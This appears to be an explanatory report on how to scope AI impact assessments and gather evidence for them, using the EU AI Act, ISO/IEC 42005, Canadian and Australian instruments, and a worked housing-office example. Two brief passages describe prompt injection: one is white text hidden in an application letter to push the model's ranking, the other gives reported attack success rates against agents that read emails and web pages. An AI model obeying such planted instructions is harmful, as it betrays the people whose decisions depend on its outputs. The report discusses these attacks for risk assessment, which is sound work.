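# Scoping and Evidence Gathering in AI Impact Assessments

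## What an AI impact assessment is and what evidence it needs

An AI impact assessment is a documented examination of how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. A government department might carry one out before it lets software rank applications for public housing, and a bank might do so before it scores borrowers with a new tool. The assessors describe what the system is for, whom it will affect and what could go well or badly, and they attach evidence for those judgements. Decision-makers then use the document to help decide whether to put the system into use.

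The practice predates the current wave of AI. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traced the European version to human rights impact assessments, which companies have carried out for projects such as mines, and to privacy or data protection impact assessments. Mantelero also warned that few people had experience applying human rights assessment to AI, and that there was no settled method for identifying and weighing the risks to rights.

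### Models, systems and the organisations behind them

Suppose a city housing office buys an AI assistant from a software company to help with applications for emergency housing. The assistant reads each application and its attached letters and suggests an order of priority, but caseworkers make the decisions. The assistant uses a language model that the software company rents from an AI laboratory.

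The AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, here the language model. The AI system is the model together with its instructions, filters, tools, data connections and interface, here the whole assistant. Evidence about the model may not apply to the system. For example, if the assistant cuts every medical letter off after two pages before passing it to the model, the model's excellent published score on long documents doesn't show what happens to applicants with long letters. An assessment therefore needs to record the configuration: the exact model version, instructions, settings, filters, tools and data sources in use.

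A provider is the organisation that develops a model or system and supplies it to others. A deployer puts an AI system to use in its own work or service. The definitions in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, are close to these. As printed beside the text of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, they also count as a provider a company that has a system built for it and sells it under its own name, and they leave out of "deployer" anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. So the laboratory and the software company are providers, the city is a deployer, and an applicant who asks a chatbot for help with the form is neither. (A deployer that changes a system far enough can take on a provider's legal duties.)

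Because of this division of roles, the laboratory knows what went into the model, while the city knows who applies for emergency housing and what caseworkers do on a difficult day. Recital 93 of the Act, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, explains that deployers have duties because they know the context of use and the people in it, and so can spot risks that developers did not foresee.

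### Neighbouring exercises

Organisations examine AI systems in several other ways, and the names get mixed up. The housing assistant shows the differences.

| Exercise | What people do in it | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Run a model or system on chosen inputs and score the outputs | How often does the model pick the right date out of an eviction notice? |
| Audit | Compare a system or an organisation with stated criteria | Did the office keep the records of overruled rankings that its policy requires? |
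| Risk assessment | Estimate how likely and how severe particular harms are, so as to decide which to treat first | How likely is a week-long outage in winter, and how bad would it be? |
| Data protection impact assessment | Examine whether a planned use of personal data is necessary and what it may do to people's rights | Does the office need full medical letters, and how long may it keep them? |
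| AI impact assessment | Judge how the system may change things for the people it affects | Who will wait longer for a home, and who less long, once caseworkers work from the ranking? |

Mantelero points out that EU law on digital matters does not distinguish between impact assessment and risk assessment, so a document's title is a poor guide to its contents. In practice, a risk assessment starts from a list of possible harms, which may include harms to the organisation itself, while an impact assessment starts from the people affected and should also cover benefits.

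The overlap with data protection is larger. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines both assessments. It covers the legal basis for using the data, the duty to collect no more than necessary, storage limits, and the rights of access and erasure, and it includes a heading for risks to people. But the starting point is always personal data, and a chatbot that handles almost no personal data can still cause an anonymous visitor to lose their home by giving them the wrong deadline.

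### The main instruments

The most general guidance comes from the two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), usually cited by its number, ISO/IEC 42005:2025, is for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems, whatever its size. One half concerns the process: when to assess, who is responsible, which uses count as sensitive, who approves the result and how to keep it under review. The other half sets out what to document:

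- the system's functions, capabilities and purpose, with its intended and unintended uses
- the data and their quality
- the algorithms and models, and how their makers developed them
- the deployment environment, including geographical area, languages, complexity and constraints
- the people the system affects directly, and other interested parties
- actual and reasonably foreseeable benefits and harms, system failures and foreseeable misuse (use that the maker did not intend but could reasonably expect)
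- measures to deal with the harms and benefits

The list provides a good structure, but a heading such as "languages" can take one line or a month's work. The standard is also voluntary. Under the AI Act, a company can presume that it complies only by following harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists just one so far for high-risk systems, on quality management. A deployer that fully follows ISO/IEC 42005 has therefore not necessarily met its duties under the Act.

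Those duties are in Article 27, which requires some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a "fundamental rights impact assessment". It covers the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applicants, scoring exams or deciding who gets public benefits, but not critical infrastructure. The requirement applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that screens CVs with AI has no duty under Article 27, even though the system is high-risk.

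Before first use, the deployer has to describe:

- (a) its own processes in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose
- (b) how long and how often it means to use the system
- (c) the categories of people and groups likely to feel the effects
- (d) the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information
- (e) how it will put human oversight into practice
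- (f) what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms

The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results, and update the information when any of these elements changes. Most of the six points cover facts about the deployer's own operation. Evidence about how the system behaves is needed mainly for point (d), which directs the deployer to what the provider has supplied. None of the points obliges the deployer to test anything. Recital 96 is a little more demanding. It expects the deployer to consider relevant information beyond the provider's instructions, and suggests involving representatives of the groups affected, independent experts and civil society organisations.

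*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, including the Article 27 duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. As of December 2026, then, no deployer has to carry one out under the Act yet. The rules for high-risk systems tied to regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. Systems already in service on the new date stay outside the high-risk rules unless someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. On a plain reading, a housing office that switches its assistant on in spring 2027 and leaves the design alone has until that 2030 deadline. It would still have good reason not to wait, because the assistant will be dealing with applicants from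 2027.

The same regulation rewrote two paragraphs of Article 27. Under the old text, the fundamental rights assessment would "complement" an existing data protection impact assessment. Now the deployer may cross-refer to the relevant sections of that assessment, or copy them in, where they already meet an obligation. Under the other rewritten paragraph, the questionnaire template that the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, has to develop must leave room for such cross-references. The template is still a draft. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, dated 16 November 2026, comments are open until 15 January 2027 and the AI Office is looking for deployers to try the draft on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final.

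Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, by contrast, is a scored questionnaire, and it binds only federal departments, under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019. A department must complete it before an automated system starts to make or support administrative decisions, and must publish the results. The answers produce an impact score, as a percentage of the maximum, which places the system on one of four levels: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. Answers about safeguards earn mitigation points, and a department that earns at least 80% of the available points has its impact score reduced by 15%. A raw score of 56% then becomes 0.85 × 56 = 47.6%, which moves the system from Level III to Level II. Because a human must make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II, a department's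 answers about its own safeguards can determine whether the system may decide by itself.

Colorado, by contrast, has dropped its plan to require impact assessments. Its 2024 AI act would have made deployers carry them out, but it never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026, two months before the start date, and that the governor then signed a replacement. The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), does not require impact assessments of developers or deployers. From 1 January 2027, deployers must instead give people notice, explain adverse decisions and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the same date. On 26 October 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce was still objecting to an interim draft in *Comments on the Interim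 Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The new law does require developers to give deployers some of the information an assessor needs: the intended uses, the categories of training data as far as they know them, the known limitations and any material updates.

### Four kinds of evidence

Whichever instrument applies, the evidence comes from four places.

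Training data are the material the model learned from. Records of their sources, dates, languages and labels can show what the model had a chance to learn and whose circumstances the data cover poorly or not at all, but not how the model behaves. If the laboratory's data contain few medical letters in Somali, that is a reason to test the model on Somali letters. It may still handle them well, since models often carry over what they learned in one language to another.

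Evidence of model behaviour comes from running the model, or preferably the whole system, on known inputs and examining the outputs. These tests can show how often the assistant misranks a certain kind of application in a certain configuration, but not how many such applications arrive or what caseworkers do with the rankings.

A deployment route is a path by which a model reaches people, such as a consumer app, a programming interface or a product built by another firm. Contracts, product documentation and technical records can show who can reach the system, which version they use and which filters apply. For example, local charities might submit applications through their own software, which strips out the attachments. Evidence about routes would reveal this, but it does not show what people do once they have access or whether anyone is worse off as a result.

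User behaviour covers what people ask of a system and how they act on its outputs. Assessors learn about it from observation, interviews, experiments and records of use. It can show whether caseworkers read the file or just accept the ranking. It reveals little about why the assistant ranked a file as it did, and it easily misses people who never became users, such as an applicant who gave up at the first screen. Records of use also tend to cover only what happens in the system, so assessors have to check the housing office's other files to learn whether a family got a home.

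A claim about impact nearly always needs several of these at once. Say the office wants to know how many households a year will wait longer because the assistant misreads long medical letters. A rough estimate is

$$H = N \times p \times e \times f$$

where $N$ is the number of applications that pass through the assistant in a year, $p$ the share with a long medical letter, $e$ the share of those that the assistant wrongly ranks low, and $f$ the share of wrong rankings that caseworkers follow. With invented figures of 10,000 applications, 4%, 15% and 70%, the answer is 42 households. Knowledge of the deployment routes stands behind $N$, testing behind $e$, and the study of users behind $p$ and $f$. Training data supply no factor at all, though they may be why anyone thought of checking medical letters. Note that $f$ has to be the rate for wrong rankings in particular. If caseworkers catch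 errors more often than they overrule sound advice, their overall rate of agreement will overstate the harm.

Now suppose the 15% misranking rate came from letters that evaluators typed, and the 70% rate at which caseworkers followed wrong rankings came from a two-week trial with a light caseload and a researcher in the room. In January the letters are crooked scans and the backlog is long. The assistant misranks 30% of them, and caseworkers follow 90% of the wrong rankings. The estimate rises from 42 households to 108, even though the original rates were measured correctly.

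The central difficulty is that people gather evidence under one set of conditions and use it to judge another. An assessment needs to judge the system under production conditions, meaning the inputs, configuration, users, workload and surroundings it meets in real use. Better measurement helps only partly, because an assessment that has to come before first use cannot draw on records of that use. Article 27 also allows a deployer, "in similar cases", to rely on earlier assessments or on one the provider carried out, but it does not define "similar". A city with typed letters and no backlog might seem similar enough, but a provider's assessment of the same assistant there would have led the housing office to expect fewer than half the delays.

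## Deciding what the assessment covers

An assessment boundary is the stated list of system versions, uses, people, places and dates that an assessment covers and leaves out. Assessors should write it before they gather evidence, because a test or an interview only helps if it bears on something inside the boundary. For the housing office, the finished list might look like this:

1. Decision: whether to switch the assistant on for all emergency applications on 1 March 2027, run a longer trial, or drop it.
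2. Unit: the work process from a submitted application to an offer or a refusal.
3. Configuration: release 3.2 of the assistant, with its model version, instructions and two-page limit on letters as they stood on 11 January.
4. Uses: ranking applications, answering caseworkers' questions about a file, and drafting letters, which the supplier does not support.
5. People: caseworkers, applicants and their households, and the households that move down when others move up.
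6. Places, languages and dates: the main office, applications in English and Somali, findings valid until 31 August 2027.
7. Exclusions: the branch office, because it will not have the assistant before the autumn.

Each entry depends on the ones above it, but assessors usually work through them all more than once. For example, listing the people affected often reveals a use that nobody had mentioned.

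### The decision and the unit

What an assessment covers depends on the decision it will inform, so the first step is to establish what that decision is, who will make it, when, and what the options are, which must include not going ahead. An office deciding whether to buy an assistant needs a comparison with rival products and with the cost of two more caseworkers. An office that wants to extend its existing assistant to rent disputes needs to know about the people in those disputes. According to *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, an assessment has to feed into the choice to deploy, and it fails if it only supplies reasons for a choice already made.

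Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), written for Australian government bodies, officials first describe the problem without mentioning AI or any other solution. For example, they would write "applications wait nine days before anyone reads them" rather than "caseworkers have no ranking tool", which presupposes the solution. Only then do they state how AI would help and what else might, since the alternatives may be cheaper, safer or more reliable. If most of the nine days are spent chasing missing documents, a ranking tool will not shorten the wait much, and the assessment should also cover the page where applicants upload their documents.

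The assessment document also needs an owner. *FRAIA in action* (2024), Rijks ICT Gilde's report on Dutch pilots of a rights assessment for algorithms, recommends defining the document's purpose, owner and version before the process begins. In human rights assessments of business projects, the equivalent is a written "terms of reference", which the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Phase 1* describes as the product of scoping.

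An AI impact assessment can cover the model, the system or the whole work process around it. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 38 assessment methods, some of which assess models, some systems and some services. The resulting reports typically mention the actual use only briefly. Bogucka and colleagues also see growing agreement that an assessment should concern a specific use.

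A workable rule is to assess the smallest unit that contains every step between the system's output and the effect the decision-maker cares about. A laboratory deciding whether to release a model may have to assess only the model for many questions, because it does not yet know most of the uses. The housing office also has to assess how its caseworkers use the rankings, because its estimate of delayed households depends on the share of wrong rankings they follow, which no test of the model will reveal.

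### Configuration, uses and people

Next the assessors specify the configuration, including the exact wording of the instructions. If the supplier won't disclose the model version, the assessors record the refusal and check whether the contract requires the supplier to announce changes to the model.

Uses take more work, partly because people tend to list features instead. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) defines an intended use by who will use the system, for what task, and where they are at the time. Several features may serve one use. Suppose the housing assistant has a box where caseworkers can type questions about a file. Question answering is the feature, and one use would be a caseworker at the front desk checking whether a file contains a medical letter while the applicant waits. An evaluator can test that use because the description implies that questions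 will be short and typed in a hurry, and that nobody will open the file to check the answer.

Much foreseeable misuse is innocent. Caseworkers will type "write the refusal letter" into the question box because it saves them twenty minutes. A manager may start to compare caseworkers by how often they overrule the ranking. Some misuse is deliberate. An applicant might hide white text in a letter that instructs the model to rank the file first. To find such uses, assessors can look at what the interface permits, what staff did with the previous tool, and which shortcuts the workload encourages.

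Microsoft's template has separate fields for restricted and unsupported uses. Restricted uses are those that a law or company policy limits. A use is unsupported if the team did not design or evaluate the system for it, or if people should avoid it. The distinction helps teams write instructions for users, but calling a use unsupported doesn't prevent it, so it may still belong in the assessment.

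The list of affected people has to extend well beyond users. When the assistant wrongly moves one household up the ranking, others move down, and they will probably never find out why. Applicants' children are affected too, as are charities that help with the forms. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests a workshop with a varied team to map direct and indirect stakeholders, but a workshop of officials will still miss things. ECNL's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, a learning module for civil society groups, recommends bringing in affected people or their representatives while the scope is still open. It also notes that in welfare systems, migrant organisations can point to language barriers, mismatched documents and informal housing. For example, someone who sleeps on a friend's sofa has no tenancy agreement to attach, and a housing office that learns this early can include such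 applications in its tests.

The scope should cover places, languages and dates, both present and future. In Microsoft's template, teams list where the system runs now, where the next release will run and where it might run later, and then do the same for languages. The assessment should also state the period the evidence describes and the date after which nobody should rely on that evidence without reviewing it again.

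Assessors should list everything they leave out, with a reason for each exclusion. If the reason is "low risk", they need evidence for it, because that is a conclusion. "We had six weeks and no Somali speaker" is a good reason to record, because the decision-maker can see from it that the risk to Somali-speaking applicants is unknown, and perhaps that the office should hire a translator before March. Assessors should also state what event would bring each excluded item back into the assessment.

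### From a worry to something observable

Once assessors have set the boundary of an assessment, they need to decide what to look for within it. A manager's fear that a tool will "make people lazy", for example, is too vague to measure. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a procedure for turning such concerns into constructs, which are explicit definitions of the properties, behaviours and outcomes that an evaluation should capture. This procedure, called context specification, comes before anyone picks a test or a metric.

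The inputs are facts about the workplace: who takes part, what the system is for and how people might vary its use, the constraints and norms they work under, the available documents and logs, and the rules that apply. The activities come in three stages. The team first uses interviews, workshops, surveys and reading to find out what matters to people. It then groups and filters the answers into candidate constructs. Finally, it sketches how the system's behaviour could lead to each outcome and what someone could observe along the way. Holmes and colleagues call this sketch a linking mechanism. They allow for using language models in the reading, for example to extract constraints from policies and logs. But informal workarounds and time pressure are rarely written down, so the team usually has to talk to people to learn about them.

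The main output is the Context Brief, which records the stakeholders, intended and likely uses, constraints, decision points, suspected mechanisms and main uncertainties. It also records the evidence needed to address each uncertainty, and whether a computer test can supply that evidence or only observation at work can. The brief maps each concern to a construct, and each construct to candidate indicators, which are not yet final metrics.

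In their worked example, a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees and 20 regions wants to use a third-party tool to screen applicants for Rail Operations Controller, a safety-critical job. It is intended for use only before the interview. The tool ranks the candidates, and human resources staff can ask a chatbot about them. Holmes and colleagues match four concerns to constructs. The definitions and observations in the last two columns below illustrate the remaining steps.

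| Concern | Construct | A definition an evaluator could use | Something to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tool save time or create rework? | Productivity | Staff hours per filled post, counting time spent correcting the tool | Hours logged before and after the tool arrives |
| Do employees over-rely on it and lose skills? | Over-reliance | Screeners keep a highly ranked candidate whom they would have rejected on the application alone | Decisions on the same applications with and without the ranking |
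| Does liability shift to frontline staff? | Accountability | Screeners answer for rankings they can't explain or change | Who had to explain the last ten disputed rejections |
| Who benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity | Equally qualified candidates from different groups reach interview at different rates | Interview rates, after independent reviewers have graded the applications |

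Writing the definitions reveals problems that are not obvious from the names. The second concern, for instance, combines two properties, over-reliance and loss of skill. An evaluator can detect over-reliance in a week, but a loss of skill may take a year to appear, and detecting it requires repeatedly testing screeners without the tool.

An assessment that covered only the model would leave out most of the sample brief. Holmes and colleagues list three mechanisms: screeners rely on the ranking when time is short, chatbot summaries influence how they see a candidate, and the selection criteria may not match the skills needed to manage disruption on the railway. To illustrate the first with invented numbers, suppose that 200 people apply, 20 of them are strong, and the model places 16 of the 20 in its top 40. A test of the model would show that it found 80% of the strong candidates, however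 many applications the screeners read. If they read all 200, the other four strong candidates still have a chance. If they have time for only the top 40, the tool has in effect rejected those four.

The summaries raise a different problem, because a chatbot could be accurate in every sentence and still lead a screener to open the application looking for confirmation of what the summary suggested. A test of factual accuracy would not detect this. If the test's criteria define "strong" applicants as those whom past screeners shortlisted, a model can score very well by repeating those screeners' preference for tidy CVs over experience with a blocked line.

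The brief therefore calls for the operator to find out how often screeners overrule the ranking and in which direction, whether they read the summary or the application first, whether anyone records overrides, and how the skills of shortlisted candidates compare with industry norms. A low override rate alone would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the tool is excellent or that screeners defer to it too readily.

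Even this method can miss people. The example lists screeners, managers, an operations representative and the candidates as stakeholders, but leaves out the passengers whose trains the new controllers will direct, although they have the most to lose from a bad hire. More importantly, the rail operator is hypothetical. Holmes and colleagues say that the method still needs trials in real deployments, that many organisations lack the skills to run it, and that it depends on decent internal documents. The steps are worth borrowing, but there is no measured evidence yet that assessments which use them find more harms.

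### How templates handle scope

Published templates and guides settle some of these choices and leave others open. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), whose current version took effect on 15 December 2025, uses the "AI use case" as its unit of assessment. The agency's *Appendix A* defines this as a specific application of one or more AI systems to achieve certain objectives or perform certain tasks. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* starts instead from the administrative decision and includes any system that makes or supports one at any point.

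| Source | Unit | How assessors state the use | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A system, with a set of questions repeated for each intended use | Who, what task, where | Nothing automatically; the template covers restricted and unsupported uses |
| Digital Transformation Agency | A use case | Problem, way of using AI, intended outcome | Incidental uses such as grammar checks; early experiments that commit nobody and risk no harm |
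| Government of Canada | A system that makes or supports an administrative decision | By the part it plays in the decision | Research on sample data; clerical checks; fixed legal rules that need no judgement |

The Canadian approach is clear about systems that officials might be tempted to exclude. It covers a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action, but not one that directs clients to government websites. A system stays in scope even if a human makes the final decision. A pilot is also in scope, provided its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. The housing assistant would be in scope under both rules. But the approach leaves a gap, since a department would learn that its public chatbot gives out wrong deadlines only if it assessed the chatbot voluntarily.

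General-purpose tools are hard to scope under any of these schemes. For a product such as Microsoft Copilot, Australian agencies may treat all the uses as one complex use and apply the controls for the riskiest part, or they may assess each use separately, with its own risk rating and accountable owner. A single assessment involves less paperwork, but separate assessments produce better evidence, because an error rate averaged over drafting emails and summarising benefit claims doesn't show how often the tool gets either task wrong.

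Even a good template leaves a lot to the people who fill it in. *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*, by Whitman, Atkinson and Garland, applies Microsoft's template to a public chatbot that the New Zealand innovation agency Callaghan Innovation planned to pilot from October to December 2024. The copy released under the country's Official Information Act may be a draft, since its sign-off table is blank and it has "[INSERT]" in place of a list of languages. Officials withheld the table of benefits and harms.

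The remaining entries show how a scope can go wrong. The assessors listed one intended use, for anyone in New Zealand looking for answers from government websites. But the data section limits the first index mainly to information for small businesses, so the system held little for other intended users, such as tenants or pensioners. The assessors ticked "simple" for the deployment environment, which in the template means few input options and few surprises, although members of the public could type whatever they liked in any major language. They also answered "No" to the question of whether use or misuse could affect access to benefits or services, even though one of the ready-made prompts on the landing page was "what benefits am I entitled to as a business owner?"

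The assessors explain this elsewhere in the document by saying that outputs are not advice and that nobody should decide on the output alone. This treats a disclaimer as a description of how people behave. People who ask what they are entitled to are likely to act on the answer, and the assessors wrote that users "may choose to act on the outputs". The document also describes the configuration loosely, naming "OpenAI's current large language model" in one passage and ChatGPT-4o in another. Under the first description, the supplier could have replaced the model halfway through the pilot and the assessment would still have seemed to apply.

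### How wide to draw the boundary

A narrow boundary lets the assessors finish before the decision is due. A team that sets out to assess "the effect of AI on housing in the city" will probably have nothing to report by then. A narrow boundary also lets the assessors test a fixed configuration on stated uses, and lets somebody else repeat the work. It makes responsibility clearer too, because the people who own one use can act on the findings.

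The argument for a wide boundary is that harm often reaches people indirectly, as it does for the households pushed down the queue. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) presents an interview-based audit that covers a project's governance, its account of how its activities should lead to its goals, its model and data, and its social, environmental and economic impacts. The audit is mainly for outside researchers, non-profit groups and public bodies that examine systems already in use, and it suits a public debate about whether a project does the good it promises. An office with three weeks left before first use would struggle to carry out such a broad audit, and would have no record of effects to ask about.

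Assessors can avoid much of the conflict by listing many uses and testing only a few, provided they mark in the document which uses they have not tested. Listing a use takes minutes, while testing it may take weeks.

A usable rule is to list a use if people could reasonably be expected to make it and if something the assessors might learn about it could change the decision or a condition attached to it.

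Refusal letters show how this differs from including only the most common uses. Suppose caseworkers draft 300 letters a year with the assistant, 3% as many as the 10,000 applications it ranks. If 10% of the letters state the wrong appeal deadline, and half of the households who receive one miss their appeal because of it, then

$$300 \times 0.10 \times 0.50 = 15$$

households a year lose their chance to appeal. That is fewer than the assistant's ranking errors delay, but losing an appeal may be worse than waiting, and a fixed paragraph with the correct date would prevent it. The finding would change a condition of use, so letters belong inside the boundary. A caseworker who asks the assistant to shorten the staff newsletter meets the first condition and fails the second.

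The weakness is that a project team keen to launch can always claim that nothing it might learn would change its mind. To make this harder, the team should write down its reasons before any results come in, and someone outside the project should be able to challenge them. Rijks ICT Gilde recommends that an independent supervisor guide the discussion to keep it objective. It also seems right to lower the threshold for inclusion when the possible harm is severe, so that the assessment still covers a rather unlikely use if it could cause someone to lose their home.

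When a use meets the rule for inclusion but nobody can test it in time, it should stay in scope as an open question. The decision-maker can then block the use, allow it with monitoring, or wait. Excluding it would hide a choice that the decision-maker still has to make.

### When to reopen the assessment

A boundary describes a system at one moment, and most of its entries will change. Five kinds of change should send the assessors back to it:

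- A new model version. Findings about behaviour need checking, and so do findings about staff, who learned when to trust the old version.
- New instructions. One added line telling the model to favour families with children could reorder the whole queue, with no change to the model.
- A new tool or data source. A link to benefit records brings in new personal data, new errors and people who never applied for housing.
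- A new user group. If charity workers gain access, findings about trained caseworkers don't carry over to them.
- A new purpose. A ranking built to decide who gets a home first may be quite unfit to decide who must leave a shelter, and this change usually calls for a fresh assessment.

Official triggers are similar but leave gaps. Canadian departments need an updated assessment when they upgrade a system's analytical capabilities, change the population of clients, or use it for another service. They don't need one for routine maintenance, security patches, an unchanged move to cloud hosting, or retraining that has no significant impact on how the system functions. But a department can only learn whether retraining had such an impact by testing. One safeguard that takes little effort is to keep a fixed set of old cases, run them after every change, and reopen the assessment if the results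 change.

Some changes come from vendors. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, which sets out the mandatory steps for Australian agencies, advises them to watch for these changes and to use contracts to obtain information about updates. Other changes are gradual, as when caseworkers slowly stop opening the files, and only a scheduled review will catch them. Australian agencies must review high-risk uses at least every 12 months. Microsoft's template requires a review at least once a year, as well as before each new release stage and whenever a team adds an intended use. The EU rule is looser. As the law firm Freshfields summarises it, deployers must update a fundamental rights impact assessment when they consider that a relevant factor has changed, so an update depends on their noticing the change.

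Exclusions need the same attention. An Australian agency that adopts a use it judged out of scope must review that judgment if the scope, usage or operation changes materially. In the housing office, the branch was excluded because it would not have the assistant before the autumn. If branch staff start borrowing main-office logins in June, the exclusion no longer holds because they already have access to the assistant.

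## Tracing the routes by which the system reaches people

Most systems reach people by several routes, and the same model can behave differently on each. Some routes don't appear in any contract, such as when branch staff borrow main-office logins. Assessors need to map the routes from the model to everyone it affects and note who can change what passes through at each link.

### Drawing the map

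It helps to trace the routes from both ends. Starting from the model, assessors read contracts, invoices and technical documents to learn who passes it on to whom. Starting from an affected person, such as an applicant with a refusal letter, they ask who or what produced each part of the letter. In the housing office, the supplier's documents show a single route, from the laboratory to the software company, the assistant, the caseworker and finally the applicant. Interviews might reveal three more: charities submit applications through their own software, some caseworkers paste long files into a free chatbot on their phones, and some applicants write their letters with a chatbot, so the assistant ranks text that another model wrote.

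Documents can be wrong about what a route does, so it's worth testing each one with a fictitious medical letter that has one odd fact on page one and another on page three. The assessors submit the letter through the website, the charity software and the office scanner, then ask the assistant about both facts. If the page-three fact is missing every time, something cuts long letters on all the routes. If the page-one fact is missing only from the charity's application, the charity's software lost the letter.

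A route can also run through other AI systems. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another, on the ward, uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm. The first system's vendor recalibrates it on data from more recent patients, and its scores for elderly people improve. But the ward system then receives scores unlike those its maker validated it on, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The map should therefore continue past the first output to any system that takes that output as input.

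### Who controls each route

A programming interface, or API, lets one firm's software send requests to another firm's model. A cloud reseller offers the same access on its own platform. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on extra examples. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run a copy of the model. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as filling in web forms. In the table, "builder" means the firm that makes a product with the model. The entries describe the usual arrangements, which a contract can change.

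| Route | Instructions | Filters | Updates | Logs | Provider's test results that still apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | Provider, plus what the user adds | Provider | Provider, at any time | Provider | Tests of the app itself |
| Programming interface | Builder | Provider's basic set, plus the builder's | Provider releases and retires versions; builder may choose when to switch | Provider and builder each hold part | Tests of the bare model, until the builder adds instructions |
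| Cloud reseller | Builder | Provider, reseller and builder | Reseller, sometimes later than the provider | Reseller and builder | As for the programming interface, if version and settings match |
| Fine-tuned version | Whoever deploys it | Host and deployer | Whoever tuned it | Host and deployer | None without a retest; old results suggest what to retest |
| Downloadable weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Tests of the unaltered weights, but none that relied on the provider's filters |
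| Feature inside another product | Product maker | Product maker and model provider | Either, often unannounced | Product maker | Few; the product maker's own tests matter more |
| Agent with tools | Builder, but text the agent reads can interfere | Provider and builder, plus limits on each tool | Model provider, builder and the owner of each tool | Scattered across the agent and its tools | Tests with the same tools and permissions |

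Instructions alone can change the results considerably. Anthropic (2026), the laboratory that makes the Claude models, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 1,350 pairs of requests about 150 political topics. Each pair asked for the same thing from opposite sides, and another Claude model graded the answers. Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view 41.4% of the time through the API, with no added instructions, and 60.2% of the time on claude.ai, Anthropic's own app, where it has standing instructions to engage even-handedly. But the share of pairs in which both sides got answers of similar quality rose only from 97.9% to 99.0%.

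The new model's predecessor, Sonnet 5, had acknowledged other views 45.7% of the time through the API and 52.9% on claude.ai. On this measure, the upgrade made things slightly worse for products built on the API and better for people using the app.

Assessors can't assume that API results show the worst case, because a model can do worse in the app. In Anthropic's test of long conversations about elections, the older Claude Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately throughout 93% of the conversations via the API and 87% on claude.ai.

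Providers may also fix a weakness on only one route. Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping. It changed the instructions on claude.ai, which partly solved the problem, and encouraged developers on the API to add similar safeguards. Updates to the app's instructions do not apply to the API, according to Anthropic's *System Prompts*. A support chatbot that a charity builds on the API therefore lacks this fix unless the charity writes its own.

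Published scores can also fail to reflect how the provider's own app behaves. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a filter on claude.ai that detects signs of suicidal thoughts and triggers a banner with helplines. But Anthropic ran the accompanying tests of the models without the app's standing instructions, to see the models' underlying tendencies more clearly. That is a sensible way to study a model, but the scores don't show how well the app protects its users.

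A model's name is not a reliable guide either, since Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1 is available only to approved users and through a security product. Results from tests that never trigger the safeguards apply to both, but a measurement of how often Fable 5.1 blocks biology requests would not apply to Mythos 5.1.

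Tools change the risks again. Anthropic reports a test of Claude Haiku 5.5 in which attackers hid instructions in material the model read, such as emails and web pages. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 0.2% of the time in coding tasks, 4.0% when the model used other software tools, and 24.4% when it operated a computer through its screen. An office that lets an agent click through a benefits website should use 24.4% as its starting estimate of the risk, rather than the overall figure of 7.1%, though the test left out extra protections that a product may have. Some of the gap between the three rates may come from differences between the test scenarios.

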